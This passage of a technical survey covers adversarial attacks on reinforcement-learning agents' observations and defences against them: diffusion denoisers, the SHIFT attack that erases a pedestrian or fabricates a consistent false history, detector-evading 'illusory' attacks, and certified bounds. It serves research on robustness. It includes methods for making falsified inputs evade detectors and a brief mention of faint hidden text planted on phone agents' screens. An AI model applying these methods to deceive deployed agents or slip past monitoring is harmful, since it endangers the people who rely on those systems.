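Rotation, perspective and the shift in Pong had an impact of at least 0.99 on every agent. Almost all the values in this comparison are too close to 1 to rank the agents. The only four below 0.95 belong to adversarially trained agents. The clearest case is blur in BankHeist, which ruined the ordinary agent's performance but barely affected SA-DDQN. At these settings, the evidence points slightly against Korkmaz's claim.

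The support comes from a different experiment, which varied the strength of the changes. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed, while the ordinary agent was barely affected. This reversal is a strong one because a camera might produce a uniform change in brightness by accident.

This result doesn't contradict the norm-based results, however. Adding 3.1 levels to every pixel is an ℓ∞ perturbation of 3.1/255, about three times the radius usually used to train these agents, so they were never trained to withstand it. The ordinary agent's tolerance is more surprising, because PGD can ruin the performance of ordinary DQN agents at 1/255, yet this one withstood a uniform change up to 20 times as large. An ordinary agent can thus be more robust than a robustly trained one to a change not designed to cause errors, but less robust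 to a malicious one, and a single ranking of the two agents hides this difference.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's later summary of this work, repeats the claim and adds results from the 2022 study. A perturbation computed from an ordinary agent and added to every frame had an impact of 1.0 on SA-DDQN in Pong and 0.758 in BankHeist, compared with 0.019 and 0.061 for random noise. An attacker can therefore make SA-DDQN fail without access to its weights. The experiment doesn't test whether SA-DDQN fails more easily than an ordinary agent.

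Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on the dispute only indirectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents' scores dropped sharply on simplified versions of the Atari games they had learned, while people coped. This supports Korkmaz's broader point that agents fail under changes not designed to fool them, but it doesn't show that adversarial training makes the problem worse.

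### What the frequency spectrum explains

Korkmaz offers an explanation based on the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe edges and fine grain. If F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with frequency u in one direction and v in the other, the energy at frequency f is

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all patterns with max(u, v) = f

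The Carlini-Wagner attack raised the energy at high frequencies, while compression artefacts lowered it. Changes in brightness, contrast and geometry lowered the energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that training against fine noise protects an agent at high frequencies but leaves it more vulnerable at other frequencies. According to the later summary, perturbations computed against adversarially trained agents concentrate at lower frequencies, as one would expect from this account.

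The explanation fits the brightness result but not several others. Shifting an image moves its wave patterns without changing their strength, so it leaves E(f) unchanged except for what enters and leaves at the edges. Yet shifts had an impact of at least 0.98 on every agent in BankHeist and Pong. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, and in BankHeist it had almost no effect on SA-DDQN but ruined the Radial agent's performance, although both had trained against small ℓ∞ perturbations.

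An ℓ∞ bound also allows a uniform change in brightness within its radius, so it does not restrict training to fine noise. A direct test would restrict perturbations to one band of frequencies at a time, give each band the same norm, and compare how much return the two kinds of agent lose.

### Noticing a false observation

A person watching an agent sees a moving scene, so they may notice a perturbation over time even when each frame looks normal. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) tested this with ten students, who judged runs of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They labelled 81% of the runs under a standard SA-MDP attack as false, compared with 34% of the runs without an attack and 32% of the runs under an attack designed to keep its false observations plausible. Ten participants are too few to distinguish the last two rates, but the rate for the standard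 attack was much higher, which the norm of each perturbation would not have shown.

Noticing a change also depends on knowing what to look for. *When Agents See Differently* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate phones, placed faint text at the top of an app's screen. None of the 186 people who viewed screenshots noticed it at first. Once they knew where to look, 37% still couldn't see it, and some of the others saw it only after zooming in or raising the brightness. Even specialists who are searching for a change can miss it. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean photographs with versions that contained an adversarial patch. They identified 94.5% of the patches made with an ordinary method, but only 4.2% of those whose position and colours the attacker had chosen to be inconspicuous.

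The workers in the test by Laidlaw and colleagues were looking for differences between two images, which is a much stricter standard than whether a passer-by would notice something odd on a screen. A suitable test for an attack on a game-playing agent would have people play the altered game and record whether they noticed the change and whether their scores fell. The scores would also help separate changes that confuse only the agent from those that hide what any player needs to see.

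## What happens when the attack changes what the image shows?

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on it. ℓ∞ noise of 15/255 makes the camera image look grainy, but the pedestrian is still visible. In November 2025, Sun and colleagues used this example to argue that some defences do well because the attacks they are tested against are weak. In their view, norm-bounded noise rarely changes anything that matters for the decision, so a defence that removes the noise restores all the information the agent needs. Their own attack instead removes the pedestrian from the image. The argument applies widely because most related research limits the attacker to an ℓ∞ ball, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes when making the same choice.

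### Defences that clean up the image

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real images in small steps, and a network learns to predict the added noise. A model trained on game frames can also clean a frame that an attacker has altered.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built a defence called DP-DQN on this idea. It exploits the fact that noise produces frames the game could never show. In Pong, for example, a white bar on the screen always has a brightness of 236, but PGD at 15/255 spreads its pixels between 221 and 251. The agent chooses each action as follows:

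1. It runs the altered frame through a few denoising steps, four times over, which gives four slightly different guesses at the true frame.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value among the four guesses.
3. It takes the action whose lowest Q-value is highest.

If moving forward has Q-values of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and waiting has a Q-value of 3 in every guess, the agent waits.

In Pong at 15/255, this agent scored 19.7 under PGD and 19.3 under PA-AD, while SA-DQN scored −20.8 and −20. The denoiser accounted for almost all of the improvement. Under PA-AD, an ordinary DQN agent with the denoiser scored 18.8, while an agent that chose actions cautiously but had no denoiser scored −21. However, the defence processes only 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A version with a simplified denoiser processes 93.

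Yang and Xu's (2024) *DMBP* also uses the past. Its denoiser estimates the current state from the altered observation, the agent's last action and its own earlier estimates. Errors can build up because each estimate feeds into the next, so training includes runs of several steps in which the denoiser relies on its own output. Yang and Xu designed it for robots that receive lists of sensor readings. On Walker2d, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 cut one agent's score from 84.7 to 16.5, and DMBP brought it back to 77.9. Sun and colleagues later used DMBP with images, giving it the last four frames.

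The testers gave both defences some help by matching the number of denoising steps to the perturbation. Sun and Zheng used 10 steps against the two smaller radii and 30 against the largest, although they found that the only drawback of extra steps was the added time. For DMBP, *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that the user has to set the number of steps by hand for each type and scale of noise, but a real defender may not know either in advance.

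### What a convincing false frame requires

Sun and colleagues call a frame "valid" if the game could produce it under some way of playing. They then define four properties:

- Realism: the false frame lies within a set ℓ2 distance of some valid frame.
- Changed meaning: the nearest valid frame is not the true one.
- Agreement with the history: the nearest valid frame could follow from what the agent has observed over the last few steps.
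- Closeness to the true trajectory: the ℓ2 distances between the observed and true frames over those steps add up to less than a set limit.

Nobody can list every valid frame of a game, so the experiments use approximate measures. They estimate realism by how well an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, reconstructs a frame. The autoencoder is trained only on clean frames, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The experiments estimate agreement with the history using the Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive frames, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. They use SSIM and LPIPS to estimate closeness to the truth.

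There is no direct way to measure whether an attack has changed an image's meaning, and the definition of changed meaning is broader than the pedestrian example suggests. It includes a car drawn one pixel out of place, although that would seldom change the best action.

### How SHIFT works

The attack, SHIFT (stealthy history-aligned diffusion attack), uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. The model turns random noise into a frame in five steps. During these steps, the attacker nudges the frame towards images that would make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and towards images that the autoencoder rebuilds well. The diffusion model needs training only once per game, but the attack is still white-box because the first nudge uses the agent's policy and Q-values.

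The SHIFT-O version gives the model the true history, so the false frame stays close to the real scene and differs in some detail. SHIFT-I gives it what the agent has already been shown, so the false frames can continue an imaginary episode. At the crossing, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian, while SHIFT-I makes the car appear to have already passed the crossing.

Generating a frame takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for ten steps of PGD. The 0.2 seconds is three times the 0.067 seconds between states in the Atari timing tests described earlier, although Sun and colleagues consider it fast enough for real time.

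### What SHIFT did to the defended agents

This table shows results on Freeway for an agent with the DP-DQN defence.

| Attack | Return | Actions changed | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.589 | 0.237 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 | 0.018 |

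The right baseline for DP-DQN is its own score without an attack, which was 28.8 or 31.2 in Sun and Zheng's tests, depending on the version, rather than the 34.1 scored by an undefended DQN agent. Against that baseline, PGD at 15/255 lowered DP-DQN's score by about two points at most, even though it visibly spoiled the image.

Sun and Zheng also mention that an agent that ignores the screen and always moves forward scores around 21. The defended agent therefore scored about the same as this agent under SHIFT-O, and half as much under SHIFT-I.

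SHIFT-O's changes can be significant even with an SSIM of 0.999, because they can cover little of the frame. In one example, it adds a single car in front of the agent to slow it down.

The same pattern appears in other tasks. Doom is a first-person shooting game, and AirSim is a driving simulator. The first column of returns shows an undefended agent because the published results for Doom and AirSim don't include the defended agents' returns without an attack.

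| Task | Undefended, no attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20.6 | −21 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116 | −303 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Each figure averages ten runs. The two SHIFT-O results for Doom have standard deviations of 173 and 232, which suggests that the attack ruined some episodes and left others almost intact.

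Sun and colleagues also ran both versions with at most 25% of steps attacked. In Doom, the DMBP agent kept a return of 65.4 under SHIFT-O but fell to −256 under SHIFT-I. The limit works differently in each version. SHIFT-O passes on the true frame whenever it isn't attacking, whereas SHIFT-I keeps generating imaginary frames between attacks and only stops steering them towards bad actions, so the agent never goes back to seeing the true frames.

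In Freeway, steering less even did more damage. DP-DQN's score fell to 7.4 instead of 10.6, and DMBP's to 14.6 instead of 19.2. Much of SHIFT-I's effect may therefore come from hiding the current state of the game from the agent. Showing the agent a recording of an old game would be a useful control, because it needs neither a diffusion model nor the agent's Q-values.

### Did the older attacks have a fair chance?

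The comparison supports the argument about content only if the norm-bounded attacks were as strong as their bounds allowed. An attacker who knows about a denoiser should compute gradients through it to find noise that still does harm after cleaning. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows about all defences, but they don't describe a version of PGD that uses this knowledge. In Sun and Zheng's training procedure, PGD attacks the Q-network without taking the denoiser into account.

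The timings are further evidence that Sun and colleagues' PGD did not account for the defence, unless they timed the attack on undefended agents only. Both papers used the same model of graphics card. The faster DP-DQN agent runs at 93 frames per second, so ten runs take 0.11 seconds, and ten runs of the slower one take 1.5 seconds. Ten steps of PGD took about 0.02 seconds, too little time to pass through either denoiser at every step.

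Yang and Xu's tests have the opposite weakness. Their attacker draws 20 random perturbations, runs each through DMBP and keeps the one with the worst result. This takes the defence into account, but 20 random points cover little of a space with 11 or 17 dimensions. None of the main tests in these three papers combines knowledge of the denoiser with a strong search inside a norm bound. Such an attack would have to average its gradients over several denoising runs, because the denoiser's randomness can mask them. If DP-DQN still scored about 30 on Freeway under this attack, the case against small ℓ∞ noise would be much stronger.

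SHIFT's success is easier to interpret. A denoiser moves a frame towards the nearest plausible one, so it should make little change to a false frame that already looks plausible.

Whether ℓ∞ noise can change what an image shows depends on the contrast between objects and their background. With a radius of 15/255, an attacker can lighten a dark pedestrian by 15 levels and darken the road behind by 15, which closes a gap of 30 levels. That could hide someone in dark clothes at dusk. Most objects in Atari games stand out far more, so it is plausible that noise of this size leaves the content of those images unchanged.

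The claim doesn't hold for all norms, although Sun and colleagues often phrase it as if it did. The false ball in Pong came from an ℓ1 attack in 2017. On a single Atari frame, the ℓ1 limit that matches the customary ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 is 27.7. Drawing a 32-pixel car, with each pixel differing from the road by half the brightness scale, uses 16 of that, so an ℓ1-bounded attacker could make the kind of change that SHIFT-O makes. Testing such an attacker against the same denoisers would show how much SHIFT gains from its diffusion model.

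### Staying consistent over time

*Illusory Attacks* turns consistency over time into a statistical limit. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the agent would normally observe and do over an episode, and P′ the distribution under attack. The attacker minimises the return subject to

KL(P ‖ P′) ≤ κ

where κ sets how detectable the attack may be. If κ is 0, the two distributions are identical, and no detector that relies on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

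The paper illustrates this with a single decision. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state calls for a different action. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, which cuts the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent now sees A two thirds of the time, so it can detect the attack after enough episodes. The illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Its expected return falls to 1/6 rather than 0, so the undetectable attack does less damage.

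For longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack starts from a false but equally likely state and simulates normal physics from there. In pole balancing, the attacker could start with a mirror image, with the pole leaning the other way. In tests on four control tasks, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught almost all of the older attacks but few of the illusory ones. The older attacks did more damage than the illusory ones when no detector was used, but almost none when the researchers counted only undetected episodes.

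These attacks need a model of the environment's physics, and the tests used at most 17 sensor readings. Sun and colleagues say the method doesn't scale to images. SHIFT-I has the same aim for images, but without a guarantee.

A simpler restriction links each perturbation to the one before. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that real disturbances usually persist: a position sensor that is three metres off now will probably be about three metres off a second later. A temporally coupled attack must satisfy a limit such as

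‖δ_t − δ_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄

as well as the usual radius, where δ_t is the perturbation at step t. Their defence, GRAD, treats the agent and the attacker as opponents in a game and searches for an approximate equilibrium.

Coupling restricts the attacker, so it can't make the best possible attack stronger. It is useful because it resembles real faults, which a defence trained on unrelated errors may not handle. Coupling made no clear difference against DP-DQN on Freeway, where the return was 28.5 under a coupled version of PA-AD and 29.0 under the original.

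Two detectors that look for unusually large movements of brightness between frames missed SHIFT but caught every norm-bounded attack at 15/255. Passing these detectors is weak evidence that SHIFT's frames agree with the history, since a frozen screen, with zero distance between frames, would also pass. A third detector, which looks for images made by diffusion models, recognised more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. It was trained only on ordinary generated frames, so these tests have the same flaw as the PGD comparison, except that here the detector had no chance to adapt.

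SHIFT's good realism score is also partly circular, because the attack uses the autoencoder's error to improve its frames and the evaluation measures their realism with the same kind of error.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks face a "trilemma" because they achieve only two of three properties: changed meaning, consistency with the history and closeness to the true scene. Norm-bounded noise doesn't change the meaning. SHIFT-O can contradict the history, for example by making a pedestrian vanish between frames. SHIFT-I drifts away from the true scene. Sun and colleagues call the trilemma fundamental but leave open whether a better attack could satisfy all three properties more fully.

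In a fully predictable game, if the agent has seen only true frames and they determine the next one, the first false frame contradicts them, even if it shows a valid game state. When the next frame depends partly on chance, a false frame need not contradict the earlier ones. For example, if a pedestrian at the kerb might either wait or step out, the attacker can show the outcome that did not happen, and the false frame will agree with the history and closely resemble the true one.

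Over a longer period, the answer depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose the ball in Pong covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing it in the wrong place changes eight pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, while noise of 15/255 on every pixel has an ℓ2 distance of 4.9. An attacker could therefore show a false ball on a consistent path for a whole rally and keep each frame closer to the true one in ℓ2 distance than ordinary noise would.

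The Freeway results show the same thing. SHIFT-I's frames had an SSIM of 0.990, compared with 0.746 for PGD at 15/255, even though they showed an imaginary game. The trilemma is a fair description of the driving scenes, where SHIFT-I has to replace the whole view, but the evidence doesn't show that it holds in general.

### When no policy can recover the truth

An agent can't tell a crossing with a perfectly hidden pedestrian from an empty one, but training can still change how it acts at both.

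Suppose 100 of every 1,000 crossings have a pedestrian, and an attacker hides five of them. The agent then sees 905 crossings that look empty, five of which have a pedestrian. If the penalty is 1 for braking and 1,000 for a collision, the average penalty for driving on at an empty-looking crossing is about 5.5. The best policy is therefore to brake at every crossing, including the 900 with no pedestrian.

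In such a case, it is fairer to judge robustness against the best return that any policy could achieve under the same attack than against the agent's return without an attack. That best return is usually unknown, but it is at least the return of a policy that ignores the falsified input, which is about 21 on Freeway. DP-DQN's 10.6 under SHIFT-I is therefore a clear failure, since always moving forward would have earned about twice as much. Its 21.8 under SHIFT-O may or may not be close to the best possible.

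If the agent always walked blindly, it would lose about a third of its return when nobody is attacking. To walk blindly only during an attack, it would need to recognise the attack, which it can't do if the attack is a perfect illusory one.

When the attacker can shift the agent's apparent position only by a limited amount at each step, an agent with memory can narrow down its true position. Sun and Zheng's second defence does this by keeping a set of positions where the agent might be. Suppose the agent appears to be at 3.0 on a line and the attacker can shift its apparent position by up to 0.5. The true position is between 2.5 and 3.5. After the agent moves 0.5 to the right, it must be between 3.0 and 4.0. If it now appears to be at 4.0, its true position is also between 3.5 and 4.5, so it must be between 3.5 and 4.0.

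In a maze with gold and a bomb, an agent that estimated such a set with a neural network scored 176 under PGD at this radius, while SA-DQN scored −100. The attack was not designed to exploit the agent's reasoning, and Sun and Zheng leave the design of an attack that does so as an open problem. A constant shift would be a starting point, because if the attacker always adds 0.5, the agent appears at 3.0 and then at 3.5, and the range of possible positions never narrows.

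Information that the attacker hasn't altered can help correct or expose false observations. Yang and Xu hid up to five of a robot's readings after the first step, and DMBP filled them in from the remaining readings and earlier steps. Agents trained on varied data lost little performance. This works because the readings depend on one another, and it would fail if an attacker falsified all of them consistently. Sun and colleagues concede that a single true frame, received in time, would expose SHIFT-I. A second camera that the attacker can't reach could supply that frame, and *Illusory Attacks* calls for protecting the hardware that carries the observations.

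## Can a guarantee replace testing with attacks?

Attacks only give an upper bound on J*, the agent's return under the best possible attacker. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can do more than a certain amount of damage, so it can supply a lower bound:

certified return ≤ J* ≤ lowest return under any attack tried

The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from a proof can be far apart. Suppose an agent makes one decision between three actions, which lead to returns of 10, 7 and 0. Without an attack it takes the first, and an attack makes it take the second, so J* is at most 7. A proof method that can't rule out any of the three actions certifies a return of only 0, which leaves J* between 0 and 7. A tighter proof that excluded the third action would raise the lower bound to 7 and establish that J* is exactly 7, which no number of further attacks could do.

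Comparing attack results with the certified value also helps expose mistakes. If an attack pushes the return clearly below the certified value, the proof or the code contains an error, or the attack violated the proof's assumptions.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through a network instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two actions:

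h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Q(down) = h₁ + h₂

Q(up) = h₁ + 0.2

If the true observation is (1, 0.2), the hidden units are 1.2 and 0.8, and the Q-values are 2.0 for "down" and 1.4 for "up". For an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The first input lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and the second between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. h₁ is lowest when both inputs are low, so it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. h₂ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, so it lies between 0.7 and 0.9.
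3. Adding the ranges puts Q(down) between 1.8 and 2.2, and Q(up) between 1.3 and 1.5.

The lowest possible value of "down" exceeds the highest possible value of "up", so no perturbation within the radius can change the action, whether it comes from FGSM, PGD, a learned adversary or a method not yet invented.

| Radius | Range of Q(down) | Range of Q(up) | Do the intervals certify the action? | Can an attack change it? |
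|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.3 to 1.5 | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 1.8 | no | no |
| 0.35 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.7 to 2.1 | no | yes |

At a radius of 0.2 the ranges overlap, although the action is safe. The low end of Q(down) combines the lowest h₁, which needs a low x₂, with the lowest h₂, which needs a high x₂, so no single observation can produce it. Near this observation Q(down) equals 2x₁, so it never falls below 1.6. The action is safe for any radius below 0.3, but the intervals certify it only below 0.1.

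Convex relaxations reduce this error by bounding each hidden unit with linear functions of the inputs, which accounts for both units depending on the same x₂, but they take more computation. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is harder still. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the agent was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of SA-DQN for Pong, one with convex relaxations and one with PGD. Both kept a perfect score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 1/255. The bounds certified all of the first agent's actions but none of the second's. The second agent may be just as robust, but these bounds can't prove it.

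### Why certified actions do not give a certified return

The *action certification rate* is the share of steps in ordinary play at which the bounds prove that no allowed perturbation changes the action. If the game is deterministic and the rate is 100% over an episode, no allowed attack can change the agent's trajectory or its return. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee their Pong agent's return this way.

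A rate of 99.9% gives no such guarantee. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it leaves one step at which an attack might change the action. The agent may then enter a state that never occurred in ordinary play, where nobody has checked its actions, and the attacker can continue from there. Even a rate of 100% has a similar problem in a random environment, because the test episodes visit only some of the states that could occur.

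Oikarinen and colleagues get closer to a bound on the return with what they call the *absolute worst-case reward*. At each state, they use interval bounds to list the actions that an attack might cause, then follow each one to the end of the episode. When the agent and the game are both deterministic, the lowest return found this way is a lower bound on J*. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and two possible actions at each of 80 steps give about 10²⁴ paths.

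Their practical substitute, the *greedy worst-case reward*, follows a single path, always taking the possible action with the lowest Q-value. It estimates the worst-case reward without certifying it. The estimate can be too high, because the worst path may begin with a harmless-looking action, or too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no perturbation can cause. On the first 80 steps of Freeway, it agreed with the full search at three of five radii. At the other two, it agreed in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in the remaining three.

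The table compares these measures at a radius of 1/255.

| Agent | Return under PGD | Actions certified | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, Pong | 21 | 100% | 21 |
| Radial-DQN, Pong | 21 | 89.4% | 21 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,300 | 60.2% | 0 |
| Radial-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,445 | 99.4% | 45,770 |

SA-DQN appears almost unharmed on RoadRunner under PGD, but the bounds do not rule out an attack that reduces its score to zero. The greedy path does not prove that such an attack exists. The uncertainty is even greater for an ordinary A3C agent on Pong, which scored 21 under PGD and −21 by the greedy measure, the best and worst possible scores in the game.

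A high certification rate doesn't mean an agent plays well, either. An alternative version of Radial-DQN for Freeway had a rate of 100% and scored 21.75 at every radius up to 5/255. An agent that always walks forward gets about the same score, and this agent probably learned to do something close to that.

### How training uses the bounds

SA regularisation, Radial and WocaR-RL all use bounds on the network's output during training. SA regularisation, the method behind SA-PPO and SA-DQN, penalises the largest change in behaviour that a perturbation could cause. For an agent that outputs forces, the penalty is the largest value that the MAD attack's loss, (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / (2σ²), can reach within the allowed set. Training with convex relaxations lowers an upper bound on this value, so the penalty doesn't depend on an attack having found the maximum. For DQN, the penalty is

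max( max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

where a* is the preferred action. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c throughout the allowed set.

Radial mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one, κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_adv. In its PPO version, L_adv is the usual PPO loss computed with pessimistic probabilities. An action that turned out better than average gets the lowest probability that the bounds allow, and one that turned out worse gets the highest. The DQN version penalises overlap between the ranges of the Q-values:

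L_adv = Σ_y D(y) · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + D(y)/2)

Here a is the action taken, y runs over the actions, and D(y) is how far Q(y) lies below Q(a), or zero if Q(y) isn't lower. In the two-input example, D(up) is 0.6. At a radius of 0.05 the loss is 0.6 × max(0, 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.3) = 0, and at 0.2 it is 0.6 × (1.8 − 1.2 + 0.3) = 0.54. The weight D(y) keeps the loss small when the agent confuses two actions of nearly equal value. Oikarinen and colleagues report that SA-DQN instead uses a fixed lead of 1, which can distort the Q-values when the actions' true values differ by less.

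Radial's performance depends heavily on the size of its margin. On RoadRunner without an attack, the factor of one half gave a return of 44,495, one quarter gave 20,385, and three quarters gave 4,870. The agent with the three-quarters factor scored exactly 4,870 at every tested radius, which is another case of robustness through an overly simple policy.

WocaR-RL also looks beyond the current step. It trains a second critic to estimate the return if the attack continues:

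Q_wc(s, a) ≈ r + γ · min over possible a′ of Q_wc(s′, a′)

The bounds determine which actions a′ an attack could cause in the next state s′, so training needs no attacked episodes. The policy then learns from the loss

L = −E[ (π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · Q_wc(s, a) ]

with PPO's usual limits on how far the policy can move from its previous version, π_old. Lowering this loss makes an action more likely if it has a good estimated return even under attack.

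### One inequality for all three methods

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues related these losses to the most damage an attack can do, which is the gap between the return without an attack, J(π), and the return under the best attack, J*. As before, δ is how far the attack shifts the agent's action probabilities on average. The *advantage* A of an action is its Q-value minus the average for that state, and A_wc is the advantage under attack.

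| Method | Upper bound on J(π) − J* |
|---|---|
| SA regularisation | C · δ |
| Radial | −E_attacked[A] / (1 − γ) + C_A · δ |
| WocaR-RL | −E[A_wc] / (1 − γ) + 2C · δ |

The constants are C = 2R_max / (1 − γ)² and C_A = 2γA_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max and A_max are the largest absolute reward and advantage. The subscript "attacked" means the average is over the actions the agent takes under attack.

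The Radial and WocaR-RL losses, without PPO's limits, appear as the first terms in their rows, and SA regularisation aims to lower δ, which appears in every row. Andam and colleagues use this to explain why adding the SA penalty to the other two methods helps. On Walker2d, for example, it raised WocaR-RL's lowest return under attack from 185 to 4,444. The inequality makes that result less surprising but can't fully explain it, because lowering an upper bound on the gap doesn't necessarily lower the gap.

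The first row corrects an error by Zhang and colleagues (2020), who gave the factor as 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the correction raises the factor from 9,901 to 10,000, so it has little practical effect.

These bounds are far too loose to serve as certificates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted return can't exceed 100, while the bound for SA regularisation is 20,000 · δ. This bound rules out a total loss only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average.

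Andam and colleagues' own methods use the bounds as a constraint on training, which should keep the estimated gap below a chosen share of the return. To make this workable, they drop the terms that account for changes between policy updates and replace the largest possible rewards and advantages with the largest ones observed. Training with a bound does not certify the trained agent. Their RaC-Radial agent for HalfCheetah, for example, had a tolerance of 20% but lost 37% of its return under SA-RL, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the constraint concerns discounted returns.

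### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* needs no calculation inside the network. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. An attacker can shift the centre of the noise, but if the shift is small compared with the noise, the agent receives much the same range of inputs.

For a single decision, an agent can make the choice that is most likely under noise. If that choice is likely enough, it provably stays the same for every perturbation within some ℓ2 distance, called the *certified radius*. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces this result to 2019 work on classifiers.

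*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to whole episodes. If the noisy agent's return exceeds some threshold with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under attack it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and B limits the ℓ2 length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. If p is 95%, the guarantee is 74% when B equals σ, 36% when B is 2σ and 9% when B is 3σ. The guarantee covers attackers who plan ahead and react to what happens. An attacker can reach the bound exactly for some combination of environment and policy, so improving the formula requires more information about the agent or the task.

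In 2020, Zhang and colleagues called a certified return impossible for most tasks. Smoothing provided one a year later, but for a noisier agent and a much weaker attacker. On one Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the customary ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.33. Over 1,000 frames, the attacker's total ℓ2 length reaches 10.4. To guarantee even the 74% above against this attacker, the noise would need a standard deviation of 10.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would hide the image.

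Noise also reduced performance in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains agents to find their way without colliding. Adding smoothing after training gave the largest average certified radius, 0.207. But with a noise level of 0.10, smoothing cut the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every method. The paper therefore recommends deploying the agents without the noise and treats the certificate as a check on how smoothly they behave, so the proof does not cover the agents in use.

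*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the average return directly and extends the method to ℓ1 perturbations. It assumes that the attacker alters each frame only once, when the frame arrives, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can rewrite frames already in the agent's memory.

### Lower bounds that account for risk

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace it with

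(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)]

where β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose one agent always earns 8, while another earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other. The second has the higher average, 9. With β = −0.2, however, it scores only 7.5, below the steady agent's 8.

The method, published in September 2026, certifies a lower bound on this score for a smoothed agent:

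1. Run the noisy agent many times without an attack and record the returns.
2. Work out how far an attack within the norm bound could change the probabilities of whole episodes.
3. Find the lowest score that any change of that size could produce, including changes that no real attack could cause. This turns the problem into a convex optimisation with only two variables.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 99% confidence.

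The second step relies on the strong assumption that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The 2021 work on policy smoothing proved that using the whole budget on that observation is the worst case for its ℓ2 guarantee. Li and colleagues assume the same holds for ℓ1 perturbations and for the risk-sensitive score, arguing that a first mistake affects everything that follows.

The experiments tested ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds with radii up to 1 on LunarLander, pole balancing and a maintenance problem, using noise levels of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 and several values of the β used in training. On LunarLander, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary agents, even when the certified score was the plain average. The bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8.

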